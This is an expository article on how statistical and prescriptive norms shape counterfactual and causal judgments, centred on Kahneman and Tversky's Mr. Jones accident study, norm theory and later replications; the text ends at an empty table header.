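# Statistical norms and abnormality in counterfactual reasoning about causes

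## Why does a judgment about causes need an idea of what is normal?

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. People often do it after accidents and other bad outcomes. They tend to imagine that the usual thing had happened instead of the unusual one, and to leave the ordinary parts of the story unchanged. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the early 1980s. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have studied it too, because people seem to favour unusual events in much the same way when they say what caused an outcome.

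In the stock example, someone drops a lit match in a barn and the barn burns down. The fire needed both the match and oxygen. Most people asked for the cause would name the match, and would find it odd to hear the oxygen mentioned at all. This needs explaining, because the most widely used test of causation treats the match and the oxygen alike.

### The but-for test

To decide whether a defendant caused a harm, a court usually begins by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If it would not have, the act passes the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). It appeals to people because they care whether an act made any difference to what happened when they assign responsibility, and the test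 isolates that question.

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory of causation on counterfactuals, statements of the form "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". David Hume had given a similar definition of a cause in 1748. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis's guiding idea was that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. Lewis also restricted how to reason about such statements. The reasoner changes the event in question, holds the past fixed up to about that moment, and works out what follows, but may not infer from the change that earlier events would have been different. Without this restriction, a falling barometer would count as a cause of the storm, because one could reason that if it had not fallen, the air pressure would not have dropped, and there would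 have been no storm.

If any one of the match, the oxygen and the dryness of the wood had been missing and the other two present, the barn would not have burned. All three therefore pass the test.

The problem gets worse with omissions. Suppose a gardener neglects to water someone's flowers over a holiday and the flowers die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen had. Many people count the gardener's omission as a cause but not the Queen's, even though the flowers' death depends on both in the same way.

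Courts use a second stage, called "legal" or "proximate" cause, to decide whether something that passed the but-for test should count for liability. People outside court make a similar selection without any procedure for it.

### Picking one cause out of many

This is called causal selection. *What Explains Causal Selection?* (Woodward, 2026) describes it as taking several factors to be causally relevant to an outcome, then singling out one or a few as "the cause" or "a cause" and treating the others as background or enabling conditions.

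Many philosophers have regarded singling out one condition as the cause as a distraction. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to call any one of them the cause. Lewis called the principles behind such selection "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss them. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote both passages and disagree. They argue that if the concept of a particular event's cause treated every but-for factor alike, it would add nothing to a full account of what depends on what, and people could do without it.

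Hitchcock and Knobe give the example of a student who has just failed a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three claims may be true, but only the last is worth her time, because she could sensibly drink less before the next test. On this view, selecting some factors as causes is useful because it directs attention to the ones it would make sense to change. Hitchcock and Knobe offer this as a reason for having a selective notion of cause, explicitly not as a definition of one.

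The long-used oxygen example is slightly flawed. Woodward points to experiments by the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick, published in 1991, in which people did not judge a factor to be a cause at all when it was always present. Oxygen is present practically everywhere anyone might light a match, so people may not consider it a cause, rather than just ranking it below the match. Woodward prefers the example of a match and dry leaves, because leaves are often but not always dry. This example is better for questions about frequency because both factors are sometimes missing, and one is missing more often than the other.

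### Hart and Honoré on causes and conditions

The best-known account of how people select a cause comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985). Judges often say that they settle questions of legal causation by common sense, and Hart and Honoré wanted to know what common sense consists of here. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) summarises their answer: a cause, in the central everyday sense, is something that interferes with the course events would normally take. The other things the outcome depended on are part of that normal course and are mere conditions. A short circuit or a lightning strike can therefore be the cause of a fire, but the oxygen in the air cannot.

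What counts as normal depends on the setting. Hart and Honoré imagine a laboratory whose staff normally take special precautions to keep oxygen out. If a fire breaks out there, one might well say that the presence of oxygen caused it. The chemistry is the same as in any other fire, but oxygen stands out because it is not usually present in that room.

What counts as normal can also depend on who is asking. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, repeats Hart and Honoré's case of a famine in India. A peasant names the drought as the cause, while the World Food Authority names the government's failure to build up reserves and treats the drought as a condition. The peasant sees the government's policy as part of how things always are. The authority compares India with other countries, and the lack of reserves is unusual by that comparison.

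Hart and Honoré have a second principle besides abnormality, which gives a special place to voluntary human action. Suppose A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, and just as the flames are about to die, B deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B's act, not A's, was the cause. An intended act can count as the cause even when it was perfectly natural and probable, so this principle does not reduce to abnormality. An arsonist lighting a match is therefore a poor test of the abnormality principle alone, because the act is both abnormal and voluntary.

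Critics have raised two objections to the account. The first is that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk, and lawyers may not talk like everyone else. Summers grants this but argues that psychological experiments have since supported both principles. The second objection is that the abnormality principle rules out too many causes. The sun causes a rock to warm, and pneumonia causes an elderly man's death, though these causes and their effects are all ordinary. Lipton adds that an ulcer would still explain a man's indigestion if most people had ulcers.

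These examples show that a cause need not be abnormal. They count less against the weaker claim that when several factors were each necessary and people single one out, they tend to pick the abnormal one. Lipton's different explanation is that people leave out ordinary causes because they assume the listener already knows about them and wants to hear something new. This is a serious rival because, if it is right, people select causes to be helpful in conversation, and their idea of a cause is still as broad as Mill's.

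### Two meanings of "norm"

So far, "normal" has covered two kinds of norm. A statistical norm is what happens most often. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen according to a moral rule, a law, an institution's policy or a standard of proper functioning. Failing to meet a standard of proper functioning need not involve wrongdoing, as when a heart fails. The two kinds of norm often coincide because most people follow most rules most of the time.

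Statistical and prescriptive norms can differ. Downloading pirated music, an example Summers uses, breaks copyright law and would still do so if most people did it. The act would then be statistically normal but prescriptively abnormal. Much conduct is rare but breaks no rule, such as driving home by an unfamiliar road.

People sometimes confuse the two meanings of "normal". *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) gives the example of schools that, less than a century ago, often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hand, as though the majority's habit were a rule. Hitchcock and Knobe think this kind of confusion has a psychological cause. Each kind of norm is a rough guide to the other, because people often do what they ought to do and very common acts are seldom terrible. So people may combine both kinds into a single judgment of how normal something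 is. If so, an experiment can show that normality has an effect without showing which kind of norm produced it. To study the effect of frequency alone, a researcher has to find events that are unusual but not wrong.

### Two fires, written as equations

Counterfactuals get hard to follow when several factors combine, so researchers often write them as structural equations. The geneticist Sewall Wright used such equations in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the method its present form. Each variable stands for something that could have been different, and an equation shows how the other variables determine its value.

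Halpern and Hitchcock use a forest fire with three variables. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the forest burns. Suppose first that the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire. Then

F = min(L, M).

The value of F is the smaller of the other two, so F is 1 only when L and M are both 1. If the wood is dry and either source would be enough, the equation is

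F = max(L, M),

and F is 1 as soon as one of them is.

The equals sign works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program. Setting L and M determines F, but if the forest catches fire in some third way, nothing follows about matches or lightning. Lewis imposed the same one-way rule on counterfactuals.

To find out what would have happened without the match, we intervene on M. We replace whatever normally fixes the value of M with M = 0, leave every other equation alone, and work out the result. The intervention doesn't have to be a human action, only something from outside that overrides the usual causes of M. Suppose that lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match, so that L = 1 and M = 1 and the forest burned.

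| Change made | Both needed: F = min(L, M) | Either suffices: F = max(L, M) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fire | Fire |
| Remove the match (M = 0) | No fire | Fire |
| Remove the lightning (L = 0) | No fire | Fire |
| Remove both | No fire | No fire |

In the wet forest, removing either the match or the lightning prevents the fire, so each is a but-for cause. In the dry forest, removing only one of them changes nothing because the other still starts the fire. Neither is then a but-for cause, even though the two plainly started the fire. The usual repair is to test the match in a situation where the lightning is absent too. The full definition of an actual cause specifies which such situations one may use.

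The min equation also shows a limit of the but-for test. If L stands for oxygen instead of lightning, the equation describes the barn fire, which needed both oxygen and the match. Swapping L and M leaves the equation unchanged, so whatever leads people to name the match as the cause must come from outside the equation.

People's selection of one factor as the cause might come from the choice of variables. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock assume that the forest has enough oxygen and give oxygen no variable, so it cannot be a cause in their model. They regard the choice of variables as partly subjective, but once it is made, they treat the correctness of the equations as an objective matter that can in principle be tested by intervening. Leaving out a factor explains selection only when people never considered that factor. In most of the experiments,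 people are presented with both factors, so omission cannot explain why they prefer one.

The other candidate is knowledge of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a commuter who typically leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6. One day the traffic is unusually bad and the commuter arrives at 6:10. Leaving at 5:20 might have avoided the delay, as lighter traffic would have. People still blame the traffic, and the obvious reason is that the commuter usually leaves at 5:30.

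That explanation conflates three things that can differ: which change people imagine, which event they call the cause, and which events a causal model should count as causes. Someone who took a new road home and was hit by a drunk driver may keep wishing they had taken the old one, yet readily say that the drunk driver caused the crash. The psychological research began with the first of these three, using Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's story about a Mr. Jones, who was killed on the way home after a departure from routine. The commuter's delay and Mr. Jones's death both raise the question of how knowledge of frequencies determines which alternatives to reality people consider.

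## What did Kahneman and Tversky find with the story of Mr. Jones?

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, asked students how the family of Mr. Jones, who had died in a car accident, would finish the sentence "If only...". In one version, Mr. Jones had driven home by an unusual route, and about half the students wished he had taken his usual one. In another, he had left work at an unusual time, and far fewer students changed the route while more changed the time. They used the study to illustrate a broader idea about how people judge what could happen or could have happened.

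### The simulation heuristic

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a usable answer without a full calculation. Kahneman and Tversky had already described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Johnson-Laird (2024) gives a typical result in *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky*. Most people wrongly think that a word picked from an English text is more likely to start with r than to have r as its third letter, because it is easier to search memory for words by their first letter.

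People cannot answer every question of this kind from memory. Someone who wonders how two friends will get on when they first meet, for example, has no earlier meeting to recall. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people then imagine the event. They set up the starting conditions, let things unfold and notice how easily each outcome comes about. They use that ease to judge how strongly the real situation tends towards the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky called this the simulation heuristic. They compared it to Monte Carlo methods, in which a statistician runs a model many times with random inputs and counts the results, although a mental simulation produces a sense of ease instead of a count.

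Mental simulation can serve several purposes, depending on how a person sets it up. It can start from things as they are, or from a changed condition such as a civil war in Saudi Arabia (one of the report's examples). In the second case, it is unclear whether the person should add only the war and whatever consistency strictly requires, or also change everything that a war would make probable, such as the political situation that led to it. Kahneman and Tversky point out this ambiguity and leave it open. David Lewis's rule of holding the past fixed resolves the ambiguity for his theory of counterfactuals, but people need not follow that rule in their mental simulations.

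People can also use simulation to test whether A caused B by imagining that A had not happened and judging whether B would still have happened, which amounts to the but-for test. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of telling someone that a couple would have quarrelled even if the woman had not mentioned the man's mother. They add that people can use simulation to judge whether A made B much more likely, or even inevitable.

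### Two missed flights

Kahneman and Tversky's first example concerns a near miss. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees have seats on different flights scheduled to leave at the same time. They share a limousine from town, sit in the same traffic jam and reach the airport 30 minutes after the scheduled departure. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time. Mr. Tees learns that his flight was delayed and left five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked a sample of students which man would be more upset, and 96% chose Mr. Tees.

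Almost everyone shares this intuition, but its justification is not obvious. The two men made the same journey, and both missed their flights after expecting to miss them, so Mr. Tees's hopes had not been any higher. Kahneman and Tversky propose that each man tries to imagine having arrived in time, and that Mr. Tees finds this easier because he needs to save only five minutes. The imagined alternative then works like an expectation, and he feels let down by comparison.

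They call feelings of this kind counterfactual emotions. Frustration and regret are examples, as are some cases of indignation, grief and envy. On their account, people feel worse about missing a better outcome the more easily they can imagine reaching it.

It is strange that how easily an alternative comes to mind should matter, since Mr. Crane can presumably imagine a unicorn and so should be able to imagine an empty road. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that something limits which alternatives come readily to a person thinking about a real event, and they set out to find these limits. They studied undoing, which means changing a past event in imagination so that the outcome no longer occurs. Bereaved relatives often do this, so the researchers wrote a story about a fatal accident.

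### Two versions of one accident

Mr. Jones is a 47-year-old father of three and a successful banking executive whose wife has been ill at home for several months. In the route version of the story, he leaves the office at his regular time. He sometimes leaves early to do chores at his wife's request, but he does not need to that day. The day is exceptionally clear, and he tells his friends at the office that he will drive home along the shore to enjoy the view instead of taking his regular route.

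In the time version, Mr. Jones leaves earlier than usual to do some chores for his wife and drives home by his regular route. He occasionally takes the shore road on exceptionally clear days, but the weather that day is average.

The rest of the story is the same in both versions. The light turns amber as Mr. Jones approaches a major intersection. He brakes hard and stops, although he could easily have gone through. His family recognise this as a common habit. When the light changes, he starts to cross. A light truck drives into the intersection at top speed, hits his car from the left and kills him instantly. The driver is a teenage boy under the influence of drugs.

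Each version therefore contains one departure from routine and mentions another that Mr. Jones sometimes makes but did not make that day. This lets the researchers compare wishes that he had taken a different route when that change would restore his habit and when it would break it.

The story ends with the family and their friends often thinking "If only..." in the following days. Kahneman and Tversky asked the students to complete this thought in one or more likely ways, and they analysed the first completion. They gave the route version to 62 students at the University of British Columbia and the time version to 61 others.

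The students described what a grieving family would think, which may differ from what they would think themselves. Kahneman and Tversky chose this deliberately because they were interested in the "emotional script" for a situation, their term for the reactions that people recognise as typical of it. The answers show which regrets the students considered natural. They are evidence about how the students' own imaginations work only if the students answered by consulting their own reactions.

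### The completions

| First completion | Route version | Time version |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Jones takes a different route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
| Mr. Jones leaves at a different time | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| Mr. Jones crosses on the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The truck driver is not there | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Other | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Total | 65 | 62 |

The counts add up to 65 and 62, but the report gives the group sizes as 62 and 61. The following year, the report became a book chapter, Kahneman and Tversky's *The simulation heuristic* (1982). *Predicting Without Modeling* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2005) reproduces the chapter's proportions, which match the counts divided by 65 and 62, so the percentages in the table use those totals too. It is unclear where the four extra answers came from, but they are too few to affect the pattern.

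Students changed the route about four times as often when it was unusual as when it was normal (51% against 13%), and the departure time about eight times as often (26% against 3%). Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance in groups of about 60.

Comparing across versions is important because students found the route easier to change overall, changing it 41 times and the time only 18 times. These 59 answers are sorted below by whether they restored Mr. Jones's habit or broke it.

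| | Restores the usual value | Introduces an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Route version | 33 (route) | 2 (time) |
| Time version | 16 (time) | 8 (route) |
| Total | 49 | 10 |

Of the changes students made to route or time, 83% restored what was usual. The tendency was stronger in the route version (33 of 35) than in the time version (16 of 24). Students may have hesitated to imagine the family regretting an errand that Mr. Jones was running for his sick wife, but the experiment did not test this.

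Making a detail unusual made students much more likely to change it, but the table shows that it did not always become the most common answer. In the time version, the unusual departure time came third, behind the amber light and the truck driver. Half of the answers across the two versions changed neither the route nor the time.

### Downhill, uphill and horizontal changes

Kahneman and Tversky sorted the changes people make to a story into three kinds. A downhill change removes something surprising or otherwise makes the story more coherent, such as sending Mr. Jones home by his regular road in the route version. An uphill change adds something unlikely, such as sending him along the shore on an average day. A horizontal change replaces one arbitrary value with another that is just as likely, such as having him reach the intersection a few seconds earlier. They report that uphill changes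 were relatively rare and that nobody made horizontal ones.

The terms come from cross-country skiing. A skier who glides quickly from a peak down to a valley has a long climb to get back. Kahneman and Tversky treat exceptional events as peaks and normal events as valleys, and propose that psychological distance works in the same way. If d(x, y) is the distance from x to y in imagination, their claim is that

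d(exception, norm) < d(norm, exception).

Ordinary distance, by contrast, is the same in both directions. Tversky had already found a similar asymmetry in judgments of likeness. As Johnson-Laird recounts, people tend to say more readily that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. Tversky's theory explained this by giving different weights to the features unique to each country. The skiing metaphor extends the asymmetry from comparing two things to moving between an actual event and an imagined one.

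The asymmetry explains why the same change of route can be easy in one version of the story and hard in the other. Both versions involve the same two roads, but the road Mr. Jones took determines whether the student has to move from the exception to the norm or the reverse.

Changes at the amber light are harder to classify than changes to the route or time, for which only Mr. Jones's own habits are relevant. He habitually stopped at amber lights, so by his own standards driving through would have been an exception and therefore an uphill change. But most drivers who can easily get through an amber light do not brake hard, so by the standard of drivers in general the change could be called downhill. Kahneman and Tversky do not say how they classified the 33 answers in which he drove through. If these count as uphill, the uphill total rises from 10 to 43, which is close to the 49 answers that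 restored his usual route or time, and uphill changes were not rare.

Kahneman and Tversky expected the preference for downhill changes to affect forecasts as well as regrets. They suggested that a scenario feels plausible when it leads from the present to the outcome by likely steps, with no big uphill change on the way. Plans usually fit this description, because it is reasonable to expect each step to succeed. But a plan with ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, has only about a 60% chance of succeeding as a whole. People who imagine a plan going smoothly are likely to overestimate its chances, because when a plan fails, the cause is usually a surprise that they would not readily add to the scenario. Kahneman and Tversky offered this as a hypothesis and noted that research on it was lacking.

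### Why nobody moved Mr. Jones by two seconds

If Mr. Jones had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, he would have gone through safely. No student mentioned this, though it looks like the smallest change that would have saved him. Kahneman and Tversky were particularly struck by this omission. They say it is typical, and that people do not undo events by arbitrarily changing continuous variables, which are quantities, such as time, that can take any value within a range.

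They used this finding to reject a simple explanation of undoing, that people look through all the conditions the accident required and remove the one that was least probable beforehand. In the route version, it was much less probable that the car and the truck would reach the same spot at the same moment than that Mr. Jones would take the shore road. Anyone following the procedure would therefore have undone that coincidence by separating the two vehicles by a few seconds. Since nobody did, Kahneman and Tversky conclude that what people undo is "not perfectly correlated with prior probability", meaning how likely something was before it happened.

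Changing Mr. Jones's habits changed the students' answers, so how often he did something mattered. A low probability was not enough by itself, though. He was very unlikely to arrive at that exact second, but every other second was just as unlikely, so there was no normal second to imagine instead. The shore road, by contrast, had a normal alternative. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) later examined where such norms come from.

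The two missing seconds are also hard to reconcile with the missed flights. Mr. Tees is supposed to be more upset because he missed his flight by only five minutes, so a gap of two seconds should be even more upsetting. Later research supports the idea that small gaps matter. *Understanding “almost”* (Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2016) found that people say something almost happened when a small change to the relevant causal event would have brought it about, and by that standard Mr. Jones almost survived.

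The difference may come from what readers had to do in each case. In the flight story, they were told about the five-minute gap and asked who would be more upset, so they only had to judge the size of the gap. In the accident story, they had to think of a change themselves. No event in the story explains those two seconds, but the route, the early departure and the stop at the light are all events that could have gone differently. If so, a small gap makes a better outcome feel close, but people still look for a particular event to change. Neither study tested this directly.

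### The focus rule

Students removed the truck driver in their first completion in only 31 of 127 cases (24%). Kahneman and Tversky found this notable because they thought people would naturally regard his behaviour as the cause of the accident. The preference for downhill changes does not explain the result either. A drugged teenager speeding into an intersection is about the most surprising thing in the story, so removing him should be an easy downhill change.

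They explained it with a second principle, the focus rule: people usually alter a story by changing something about the person or thing they are mainly concerned with. The students had been thinking about Mr. Jones's family, so they changed what Mr. Jones did.

To test the rule, Kahneman and Tversky rewrote the last paragraph of the story, giving the driver a name, Tom Searler, and a family. Tom's father finds him at home under the influence of drugs, as often happens because Tom uses them heavily. They quarrel, and Tom grabs some keys from the living room table and drives off blindly. He is severely injured in the accident. Some students completed "If only..." as Mr. Jones's relatives would, and others as Tom's relatives would.

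Of the students who took the part of Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by imagining that the keys were not on the table. Of those who took the part of Mr. Jones's relatives, only 28% mentioned Tom. Both groups had read the same details about Tom, so the extra detail cannot explain the difference. The 28% is also close to the 24% in the first study, where the driver had no name or family, so learning more about Tom seems to have made little difference unless students took the part of his relatives.

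The comparison does not settle whether students changed what they were paying attention to or what the family had some power over, since Tom's relatives could have put the keys away and Mr. Jones's relatives could not. The downhill preference also does not account for every answer. Leaving keys on a table is ordinary, so hiding them does not obviously restore a norm.

According to the two principles, people tend to pick out the person they care about and then mentally undo what was unusual in that person's behaviour. Kahneman and Tversky described the work as preliminary, and it rests on variants of a single story.

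### Was the unusual act also the better explained one?

Both versions of the story give a reason for Mr. Jones's unusual act. In one, he takes the shore road because the day is clear, and in the other, he leaves early to do chores for his wife. His normal behaviour needs no such explanation. Students may therefore have changed the unusual act partly because they read more about it.

The psychologists Tom Trabasso and J. Bartolone raised this objection in 2003 and ran a new experiment to test it. They wrote four versions of the story, in which Mr. Jones either took an unusual route or left at an unusual time, with or without a stated reason. Participants ranked four "If only..." sentences about the route, the time, the stop at the crossing and the boy who caused the accident by how likely they were to be on the family's mind, with 1 as the most likely. Frank and colleagues report the results.

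| Unusual act | Mean rank with a reason | Mean rank without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Departure time | 1.88 | 2.61 |

In both cases, giving a reason for the unusual act made it more likely to be regretted. The average of the four ranks is 2.5. Without a reason, an unusual route still ranked better than average, but an unusual departure time did not.

Frank and colleagues accept the objection, although they wrote their article to criticise Trabasso and Bartolone on another point. Trabasso and Bartolone had entered the story into a computer model of how readers connect events, and Frank and colleagues showed that the model's output predicted the answers no better than its input numbers did.

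The objection weakens the original experiment but does not overturn it. These ranks show that explanation matters, but they cover only unusual acts, so they can't rule out an effect of unusualness. To measure that effect alone, one would have to compare an unexplained departure from routine with the same act when it was routine. The results do suggest that part of the difference between Kahneman and Tversky's two groups came from how the researchers told the story.

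### Errors in later retellings

Writers on causation often cite the experiment, and some change its details. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, Mr. Jones usually leaves at 5:30 but occasionally leaves earlier when he has errands. The original story has no clock times and refers only to his regular time. The 5:30 departure appears elsewhere in the same paper, in the example of the commuter held up by traffic, and may have come from there.

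The computer scientist Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists Mr. Jones driving through a yellow light among the causes of the accident. In the story, he stops at the light, and many of the students wished he had driven through it. Frank and colleagues write that readers of the time version "predominantly" mentioned the unusual departure time, but it ranks third by proportion in their own table.

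A more serious error concerns the question that the students answered. Kahneman and Tversky asked them to complete an "If only..." thought on the family's behalf, not to say what caused the accident. Miller writes that they asked people to identify primary causes, although he goes on to describe the task correctly. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the participants as reflecting on the causes of the accident.

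Someone testing a cause by simulation removes a particular event and checks whether the outcome still follows, whereas someone completing "If only..." starts with the outcome and may choose any change that would have prevented it. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to see the driver as the cause, but they did not ask any of the students whether they did.

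## How do people decide afterwards what would have been normal?

The students who read about Mr. Jones's accident mostly put back what was normal for him, but this doesn't explain how people decide what is normal. In their norm theory of 1986, Kahneman and the psychologist Dale Miller proposed that people often work this out after an event, rather than comparing the event with an expectation they already had. The event reminds them of other ways things could have gone, and they judge it against those.

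### From an event to its norm

Kahneman and Miller describe how an event calls up a set of alternatives, some remembered from similar occasions and others constructed on the spot. For example, someone who knows how fond Marty was of his aunt may be surprised that he does not cry at her funeral, even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. The observer does not need to remember Marty crying, because they can imagine it.

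The alternatives then combine into a norm. Kahneman and Miller think they come to mind quickly, several at once and without deliberate control. Each comes to mind with a certain strength, called its availability. For any attribute of the event, such as the road someone took, the availability of each possible value is the sum of the contributions from all the alternatives. People then compare the event with this norm. The event seems normal if the alternatives mostly resemble it, and abnormal if the most available ones differ from it.

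They use a scene in a restaurant to show how this process differs from ordinary expectation. A guest at the next table tastes the soup and winces. If another guest then tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry, an onlooker will not be surprised, even without having predicted the second reaction, because it reminds them of the first and the two make sense together.

If each event brings to mind its own alternatives, people can judge two similar things by very different standards. Kahneman and Miller cite a study in which the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate the attractiveness of a bet on a 20-point scale. One group gave a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 an average rating of 9.4. Another group rated the same bet with an added 29-in-36 chance of losing 5 cents. This bet is strictly worse, but its average rating was 14.4. Kahneman and Miller argue that the second bet brings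 to mind other bets with a risk of loss and looks very good compared with them. The first brings to mind bets with no risk of loss, and a modest chance of $9 looks unremarkable among those.

### Normality and probability

Norm theory gives normality a numerical definition. If A(x) is the total availability of a value x, its normality is

N(x) = A(x) / A(m),

where m is the value that comes to mind most strongly. That value has a normality of 1, and every other value falls between 0 and 1.

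Suppose a drive home brings the regular road to mind with a strength of 8 and the shore road with a strength of 2. The regular road then has a normality of 1 and the shore road 0.25. If more trips along the shore come to mind and raise the shore road's strength to 6, its normality rises to 0.75, while the regular road stays at 1. Probabilities, however, have to add up to 1, so if the same strengths were converted to probabilities, the regular road would fall from 80% to 57%.

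This definition also fits the finding that no student changed the two seconds in the accident story. No other moment of arrival comes to mind more strongly than the actual one, so the actual moment's normality is close to 1, however improbable it was. Taking the shore road was less normal than arriving at that moment, even though it was far more probable.

### What people change and what they hold fixed

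When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they change only some of its features. The alternatives to Mr. Jones's drive all keep his job, his family and the city he lived in. A feature's mutability is how easily people can imagine it being different. In norm theory, only mutable features can seem abnormal, because all the alternatives share the others.

Exceptions are more mutable (easier to imagine otherwise) than routines because the two bring different memories to mind. An unusual drive home reminds people of drives home in general, most of which followed the usual road. A routine drive mostly reminds them of other routine drives, which offer little contrast with it. Norm theory thus uses memory to explain the asymmetry that Kahneman and Tversky had described with their skiing metaphor.

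The experiments on exceptions do not test that derivation directly. People who read about Mr. Jones have no memories of his earlier drives, so they learn what was usual for him from a sentence in the story. They can still construct the usual drive from that sentence, but their answers cannot show that people retrieve a norm from stored experience.

It would also be circular to call a feature mutable because people change it and then use its mutability to explain why they change it. Kahneman and Miller avoid this by naming in advance factors that should make a feature more mutable, then varying one factor while holding the rest constant. The two versions of Mr. Jones's accident varied one such factor, whether a feature was exceptional.

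Kahneman and Miller name several other factors. People change effects more readily than causes. In one small experiment, Kahneman and Miller gave participants a list of ten weight lifters in which the last entry broke the pattern, and asked those who found it surprising to correct it. Of the participants who changed one number, 86% changed the weight the athlete had lifted rather than his body weight. People also find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do. Of 138 people asked to compare Mr. George, who lost $1,200 by switching shares, with Mr. Paul, who lost the same amount by deciding not to switch, 92% expected Mr. George to feel more regret.

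The ease of imagining improvements can work against the preference for restoring what is usual. Daniel Read taught people a simple card game, showed them two hands and asked them to change one card so that the outcome would have been different. Strong hands are rarer than weak ones, so anyone removing an exception should have weakened the winning hand. A significant majority strengthened the losing hand instead. Kahneman and Miller conclude that people also find it easy to imagine changes towards an ideal, and that this tendency outweighed the tendency to remove an exception here.

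### Regret after an exception

Kahneman and Tversky had traced the frustration of narrowly missing a flight to an easily imagined alternative. Kahneman and Miller generalized this, predicting that people react more strongly to an event when its causes were abnormal. They call this emotional amplification. Byrne's (2015) survey of the field, *Counterfactual Thought*, describes a well-known case in which comparison with an alternative seems to outweigh the outcome itself. Observers judged that Olympic silver medallists looked unhappier than bronze medallists when the athletes learned their placing.

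Kahneman and Miller tested the prediction about exceptions with a short problem about hitchhikers. In it, Mr. Jones (not the man who died in the accident) almost never picks up hitchhikers, while Mr. Smith often does. Each man gives a hitchhiker a ride and is robbed by him. Of 138 people, 88% expected Mr. Jones to feel greater regret.

Although they expected Mr. Jones to regret the ride more, 77% of the same people said others would criticise Mr. Smith more severely. Kahneman and Miller infer that regret is more than the internalised blame of others. People also seem to apply different standards to the two questions, since Mr. Jones departed from his own habits, while Mr. Smith's habit itself invites criticism.

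In a second problem, closer to the original accident story, Mr. Adams has an accident on his regular route home from work, and Mr. White has a similar one on a route he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. Of 92 people, 82% thought Mr. White would be more upset.

Psychologists now call this pattern the exceptionality effect. People associate stronger regret, and related reactions, with a bad outcome that follows unusual behaviour than with one that follows routine behaviour.

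Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland looked for the effect in a more consequential judgment, also in 1986. Participants read about a man whom a robber had shot and severely injured in a shop, and they recommended how much compensation he should receive. They recommended more when he rarely visited the shop than when it was his regular one, although they judged the chance of being shot to be very low and about the same in both. Norm theory can explain how the two cases differed in normality but not in probability.

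### Repeating the experiments

Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated all three studies with 684 American participants recruited online. They preregistered the work, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Half the participants answered the hitchhiker and two-routes problems.

| Answer | 1986 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The man who almost never picks up hitchhikers regrets it more | 88% of 138 | 92% of 342 |
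| Others will criticise the man who often picks them up more | 77% of 138 | 91% of 342 |
| The driver on the unusual route is more upset | 82% of 92 | 81% of 342 |

The results are very close to the originals. Participants also rated how much each driver's accident was a random coincidence, and the averages were almost identical (5.74 and 5.67 on a seven-point scale). This fits the idea that the effect does not come from a belief that accidents are more likely on unfamiliar roads. Two thirds of participants, though, said the driver on the unusual route was less lucky.

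The compensation study did not replicate. Each of the 684 participants read one of three versions of the robbery story, in which the victim loses the use of his right arm. He had gone to his regular store, to another store for a change of pace, or to another store because his regular one was closed for renovations. Kutscher and Feldman measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The effect in the original study was d = 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.68. In the replication, it was 0.09 in the first half of the sample and 0.05 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

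The first result may have arisen because participants had been told that a typical award was $500,000, and many answers clustered around that figure. When Kutscher and Feldman removed it for the second half of the sample, the answers spread out, but the difference between the groups did not appear. Both confidence intervals end below 0.36, so an effect as large as the original estimate looks unlikely, at least for this wording. Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct the story because Miller and McFarland had not published their exact version.

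The same participants also expected the victim to feel more regret when he had gone to an unusual store (d = 0.50 and 0.56), though they did not think he was owed more money for it. Kutscher and Feldman suggest that people try to assess the harm objectively when setting compensation, as a judge or jury would, but consider the victim's feelings when asked about regret.

### How large is the effect?

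*Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) combined the results of 48 studies. In 35 of these, the researchers used an experimental design, and in most of those each participant read about either an exception or a routine. In the other 13, participants compared a person who made an exception with one who followed a routine, as in the hitchhiker problem. The effect sizes below use Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

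| Studies | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
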